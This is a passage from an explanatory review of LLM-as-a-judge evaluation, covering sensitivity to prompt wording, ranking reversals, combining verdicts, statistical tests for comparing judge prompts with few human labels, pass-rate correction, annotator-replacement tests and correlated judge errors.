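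Zhang and Li tested this explanation by calculating how much each tone moved a judge's average score towards or away from the human average:

A = |b + d| − |b|

Here b is the judge's average score minus the human average under neutral wordings, and d is the change in the judge's average when the tone changes. If a judge scores 0.54 points too high and a new tone lowers its scores by 0.20, A is 0.34 − 0.54 = −0.20, so agreement should rise. The researchers measured A on half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half, then swapped the halves. The rank correlation between A and the change in kappa was −0.68, as the explanation predicts. This is only an association, and one of the rude wordings also told the judge not to waste time on explanations, so tone was not the only thing that changed.

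The drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash came from one of its three very deferential wordings. That wording lowered kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, while the other two had little effect, even though a program that measures politeness scored all three nearly the same. So a particular wording can lower kappa sharply even when the average effect is small, and a team using this one could not have predicted the drop from the wording itself.

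Agreement varies much more when different people write the whole prompt. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had 15 researchers and 15 language models follow the same guidelines to write one prompt for each of three ways of judging relevance. Arabzadeh and Clarke discarded the prompts from three people and three models, then tested the remaining 72 of the 90 against official human labels. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of their three judges, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

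| Type of verdict | Model-written prompts: mean | Standard deviation | Human-written prompts: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not (kappa) | 0.434 | 0.05 | 0.270 | 0.31 |
| Score from 0 to 3 (kappa) | 0.215 | 0.03 | 0.215 | 0.03 |
| Better of two passages (share correct) | 0.849 | about 0.02 or less | 0.578 | 0.37 |

In Arabzadeh and Clarke's figures, the large differences between prompts were in the two simpler tasks, and only with human-written prompts. When GPT-4o gave scores from 0 to 3, its agreement was low with every prompt and hardly varied. Yet they write that scores from 0 to 3 were the most sensitive to the prompt, which their figures mostly contradict.

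A few prompts that failed almost completely could explain much of this variation. If about a third of the human-written prompts for comparing passages had scored close to zero and the rest had done as well as the model-written ones, the mean would be about 0.58 and the standard deviation about 0.40, close to the actual result. Such failures could come from replies in the wrong format, or from a judge that picks a different passage when the order is swapped, since the researchers counted a comparison as correct only if the judge chose the right passage in both orders.

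The model-written prompts used a narrower range of words, so their lower variation doesn't show that models are better at writing stable prompts. The people and models could also explain relevance in their own way, which is a bigger change than rewording a finished instruction. The study therefore shows how much can depend on who writes a prompt, but probably overstates the effect of wording alone.

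### Why rankings can reverse when agreement does not

A ranking of systems can depend on the wording even if agreement with human labels doesn't. Suppose the 1,000 items in the opening example are 500 answers from each of two systems, and the judge passes or fails each answer. The second wording changes 80 verdicts for each system. System A loses 45 passes and gains 35, while system B gains 45 and loses 35.

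| | System A passes | System B passes | Judge matches human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 400 of 500 | 395 of 500 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Second wording | 390 of 500 | 405 of 500 | 800 of 1,000 |

The system that ranks higher under the first wording ranks lower under the second, although the judge is equally accurate both times. This can easily happen when systems are close together, because a few verdicts decide their order. Overall agreement depends on all 1,000 items, so a few verdicts barely change it.

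Subasic and colleagues found reversals of this kind when they ranked four systems under five wordings. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. Tau was 0.64 on summaries, and the ranking never changed on one set of everyday dialogues.

The rankings were least stable on questions with definite answers, perhaps because all four systems answered most of these questions correctly, leaving little difference between the systems. Each ranking used only 100 items, and the researchers don't report how often the order changed when they reran the same wording, so some of the reversals could be due to ordinary variation between runs.

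In Zhang and Li's study, the judge's scores ranked passages instead of systems, and tone had little effect on the quality of the ranking. Average NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of a list of ten results, never changed by more than 0.011. The order of the passages changed somewhat, with an average Kendall's tau between 0.74 and 0.95 relative to the neutral wording. The passages ranged from irrelevant to highly relevant, so many of the differences between them were probably too large for a change of tone to reverse.

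### Does combining several wordings help?

One remedy is to run the judge with several wordings of the instruction and combine the verdicts. Like voting over repeated runs, this cannot correct errors that every verdict shares, such as the 120 shared errors in the opening example.

Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores from five wordings. The method they favour keeps a score only if more than half of the wordings agree on it. The table gives the correlation with human ratings.

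| Dataset | Original wording alone | Average of five | Shared score only, other items dropped | Shared score, with the average for other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Keeping only scores that more than half of the wordings share gives the highest correlation on all three datasets, but part of the gain probably comes from dropping items. Across all the tasks with graded scores, only 58.7% of items had such a score. The other items are likely to be the difficult ones, on which any judge would agree less well with people.

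The last column is a fairer test because it includes every item. By that measure, the method does better than a plain average on UPHELD and slightly worse on the other two datasets, but the margins of error overlap on all three. Dropping items can also distort a comparison between systems if one system's answers produce more disagreement than another's. Sending those items to human raters would avoid this problem but would cost more.

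The plain average raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12 over the original wording, with no items dropped. Even this gain may come from calling the judge five times as often rather than from varying the wording. In Yamauchi and colleagues' study, averaging five scores from a single prompt also raised agreement. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with repeated runs of one wording.

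To reduce the number of calls, they trained a small model to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, so that the judge could skip the other wordings. They estimate that this cuts the average from five calls to about two. But they assume that the first verdict would match the majority on every item, when it did so on only 44% of items with graded scores. The small model sends about 31% of those matching items, and 85% of the others, on for more wordings. Using their estimate of 4.2 calls for each item sent on, the average is about three calls, a reduction of 40% instead of 60%.

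## How can a judge prompt be chosen and checked with few human labels?

Most teams can collect only a few hundred human labels, which they need both to choose a prompt and to measure how well the judge agrees with people when using it. They should set aside separate labels for each purpose, because the prompt that wins a comparison usually scores well partly by luck.

1. Draw a random sample of the texts the judge will grade, and have at least three people label each one without seeing the judge's verdicts.
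2. Divide the labelled items into a selection part and a test part, keeping all answers to one question in the same part.
3. Compare a few prompt designs on the selection part. Any graded examples in the prompts should come from this part too.
4. Fix the winning prompt, the model version, the settings and the treatment of unreadable replies.
5. Run the judge on the test part once and report that result.
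6. Repeat the test after any change to the prompt, the model or the kind of text.

A team can reject some judges before collecting any human labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students, whose answers no expert had yet graded. They looked for scores that were missing, off the scale or the same for every answer, then compared the judges with one another. They found that the coach had cut off some answers midway, and that one judge reported made-up content that no other judge found. DeShong and colleagues treat these checks as a screening step because judges can agree with one another and all be wrong.

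### How small a difference can the labels reveal?

When two prompts are both right or both wrong about an item, that item cannot show which prompt is better. Only the items on which exactly one prompt is right count. McNemar's test uses those items alone:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only the first prompt gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

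Suppose two judge prompts differ in correctness on 10% of items, and the first is truly 3 percentage points more accurate. The first alone is then right on 6.5% of items and the second alone on 3.5%. In a sample of 200 items, that is an average of 13 items against 7, which gives a z of only 1.34. Two equally accurate prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

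The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

where p is the share of items on which the prompts differ in correctness and d is the difference in agreement. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.03, n is about 870. The table gives the smallest difference that a team would detect 80% of the time.

| Labelled items | Prompts differ in correctness on 10% of items | On 20% of items |
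|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 870 | 3 points | 4 points |

With 200 items, comparing ten rewordings of one instruction mostly wastes labels, because rewording often changes agreement by less than 6 points. It is better to compare designs that could differ a lot, such as a prompt with a reference answer against one without, or question-specific criteria against general ones. If the results are too close to separate, the team can use the cheaper design.

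### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose five prompts all truly agree with people on 80% of items. On 200 items, the measured agreement of each prompt has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the prompts make their errors independently, the highest of the five results will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average, or 3.3 points. The top-scoring prompt would appear to agree with people 83% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

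In practice, different prompts for the same judge lead to many of the same errors, which reduces the exaggeration. If, for every two of the five prompts, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of items, the exaggeration falls to about 1.8 points. With 20 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, it is about 3 points.

The test items give a figure without this exaggeration because they weren't used to choose the winning prompt. That figure still has a margin of error, about 5.5 percentage points either way for 80% agreement on 200 items. If a team dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and tests it again on the same items, those items are now part of the selection, and the team needs newly labeled items to get an unbiased figure.

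### Correcting a pass rate

Often a team cares less about single verdicts than about a pass rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable. If it knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can correct the rate that the judge reports. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. With a true pass rate of T, the judge reports

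observed rate = Se × T + (1 − Sp) × (1 − T)

Solving for T gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

T = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.70 and an observed pass rate of 70%, T is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 61.5%. The next table shows the results for 1,000 such answers under that wording and a stricter one.

| | First wording | Stricter wording |
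|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Good answers passed, of 615 | 585 | 523 |
| Bad answers passed, of 385 | 115 | 38 |
| Reported pass rate | 70% | 56% |
| Verdicts that are right | 85% | 87% |

The two wordings are about equally accurate, but their pass rates differ by 14 points. Each wording needs its own correction, which gives 61.5% in both cases. A team that switches to the stricter wording but keeps the old correction would get (0.56 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 40%, which is further from the true pass rate than either uncorrected figure.

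The correction also depends on which system's answers are used to measure the judge's error rates. In the solar-cell study, judges without references were much more lenient with some systems than with others, so a correction based on one system's answers could be badly wrong for another's.

The other difficulty is that a team only has estimates of the two error rates. Of 100 labelled answers from the example, about 38 are bad, and the specificity is estimated from those 38 alone. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would be about 10 points either way. The pass rate among the 100 human labels alone has an interval of about 9.5 points either way. The judge adds no precision in this case because the formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's errors and ignores their pass rate.

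A better method estimates the pass rate and both error rates together, by choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most likely. This would narrow the interval in the example to about 7 points, according to the large-sample formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026).

With few labels, the estimates can drift to implausible values, so Shen and colleagues' own method also confines each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. If the judge correctly failed 27 of the 38 bad answers, for instance, its specificity must lie between roughly 0.62 and 0.78. The interval narrows with more labels.

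The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, with Llama models from 2024 as judges. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Dividing the items by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates within each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels. A 9% lower mean squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, so the limits refine the estimate but don't replace more labels. The limits can also bias the estimate when the true error rate lies outside them, and the paper's theory covers only limits fixed in advance, not ones calculated from the same labels.

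When few answers fail, the judge's false-alarm rate matters most, because nearly all the answers are good ones that it could wrongly fail. In Shen and colleagues' analysis, if 5% of answers truly fail, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimated failure rate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed detection rate. A team checking a fairly safe system should therefore include plenty of acceptable answers in its sample, as well as failures.

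### Can the judge replace a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that a team can use to decide whether its judge is good enough. The test compares the judge with human raters and gives a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one rater aside. On each item, check whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
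2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract a margin from the rater's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
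5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items a judge and an expert tie on 70, the judge is closer on 12 and the expert is closer on 18. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 82% and the expert's is 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge counts as beating this expert (p is about 0.006), but with a margin of 0.1 it does not (p is about 0.23). Because the margin can decide the outcome, a team should set it before seeing any results.

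Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the time of GPT-4o on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. On ratings of news summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt. Adding four graded examples to the prompt raised the average share of raters that GPT-4o mini beat from 0 to 0.77, apparently by bringing its scores closer to the raters' use of the scale. A judge can also fail just because the sample is small, so a failure with 50 items is weak evidence against the judge.

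The test examines each rater separately, which is awkward when many people label a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this by replacing one randomly chosen human label per item with the judge's and checking how much agreement in the group falls. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, using three labels per item. The judge passes if

alpha with the judge − alpha without it + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

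is above zero in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. If the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04. On the summary ratings, where the human alpha was 0.60, substituting GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, so it failed.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. With a prompt that told judges to reason first, 35.3% of the 201 judge-dataset combinations passed. Counting a combination as passing if it passed with any of up to five kinds of prompt raised this to 47.3%. Some of this increase is probably due to chance, because the researchers picked the winning prompts by their results and did not test them on new items. No single kind of prompt passed more than 41.3% of the time.

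Judges could fail the test even when people agreed closely. In a dataset on loneliness, human raters had an alpha of 0.90, but substituting even the best judge lowered it to about 0.61. The test allows a larger loss when human agreement is lower, which makes it too easy to pass when agreement is very low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 too.

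### When more than one rating is defensible

Both tests take one label per rater per item, which hides whether a rater would also have accepted another label. Suppose ten people must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and four would accept either but all choose "no". A judge run ten times might split the same way but answer "yes" in the four runs where either answer would do.

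| | Says yes | Says no | Considers yes reasonable | Considers no reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ten runs of the judge | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The majority labels are opposite, so an ordinary check would record a disagreement, even though the human raters and the judge differ only in how they break ties. The check can also record agreement when a judge interprets the comment differently from the raters but matches their label by chance.

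Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They prove that, under their model of how raters choose, if each rater gives only one answer, you cannot tell from those answers which ratings people considered reasonable unless the instructions say how to choose when several are. Adding raters does not help, because a 50–50 split looks the same whether half the raters firmly disagree with the other half or all of them are choosing at random.

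Their remedy is to have both people and the judge mark every rating that could reasonably apply. For each rating, a team then compares the share of people who marked it with the share of the judge's runs that marked it, for instance by the average squared difference. A simpler alternative is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Whoever uses the verdicts can then decide how to treat the doubtful cases. A moderator might hide every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic, while a researcher counting clear abuse might leave the doubtful ones out.

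Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge using a single answer for each item gave a judge that performed up to 31% worse than one chosen using the set of reasonable ratings for each item, though the typical loss was smaller. Without adopting the whole method, a team with few labels could collect all the reasonable ratings for a small sample before blaming the prompt for disagreements on ambiguous items.

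### When the model changes

Changing the model version changes the judge, even if the prompt stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on the same items. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it.

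The releases may still have differed in quality. The smallest set of answer pairs had 419 items, and if two releases differed in correctness on 10% of them, the test would usually miss a gain of less than about 4 points. But the results show that an upgrade does not guarantee better judging. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on deliberately misleading pairs, while accuracy on another set, made up of ordinary pairs, went from 78% to 77%.

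A team can check an update to a judge without human labels by running the old and new versions on the same texts and counting the verdicts that change. If only 1% change, agreement with human labels must be nearly the same as before. If 15% change, the team has to run the new version on human-labelled items and recalculate any correction to its pass rates.

Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn that most of their requests used model names without a fixed version, so later requests may return different verdicts. The team should use a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, the team should record the dates of its runs and regularly repeat the check on unlabelled texts.

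### Why a vote among judges leaves shared errors in place

Adding judges may not make up for having few human labels, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, as different wordings of one prompt do. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time, but shared mistakes reduce that gain.

Yang and colleagues measured this overlap by running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote. The correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on the misleading pairs and above 0.94 for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, the formula they use predicts that a majority vote of three judges, each 80% accurate, will be only 80.5% accurate. The formula predicted the accuracy of their actual votes to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically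 off by 8 or 9.

Different models also tend to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. With Perplexity's Decider in place of Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No vote among the judges was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

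Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Others probably came from conventions that only the raters followed. On essays by learners of English, people put 36.3% of ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than 4.2% there. Adding judges that are too strict for the same reason only makes the wrong score look more certain. Graded examples from the raters might correct the strictness, though Rao and Callison-Burch did not test that.

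Averaging can still help when judges err in opposite directions, which may be why averages over three models were less biased in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. A team can check whether averaging helps by scoring the combined verdict and the best single judge on the human labels it uses for selection.

### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to tell whether the reported agreement applies to the judge that produced the paper's results. That means reporting:

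- the complete prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the dates of the runs;
- how many prompts and models the researchers tried, and which labels they used to choose among them;
- how many people labelled each item, what instructions they had, and how well they agreed with one another;
- agreement on items that played no part in the choice, with an interval, and for pass-or-fail verdicts the sensitivity and specificity separately;
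- for comparisons between prompts or judges, a paired test and the number of items on which only one was right;
- for pairs of answers, how often swapping the order changed the verdict and how ties counted;
- for votes, how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, as well as how many judges voted;
- how many replies a program could not read, and what happened to them.

The way unreadable replies are handled can make a result hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate before giving a final verdict. Pairing the weakest Qwen3 model with a much stronger one appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 points between the first round and the last. But their program recorded unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and did not save the originals, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replies becoming readable later.
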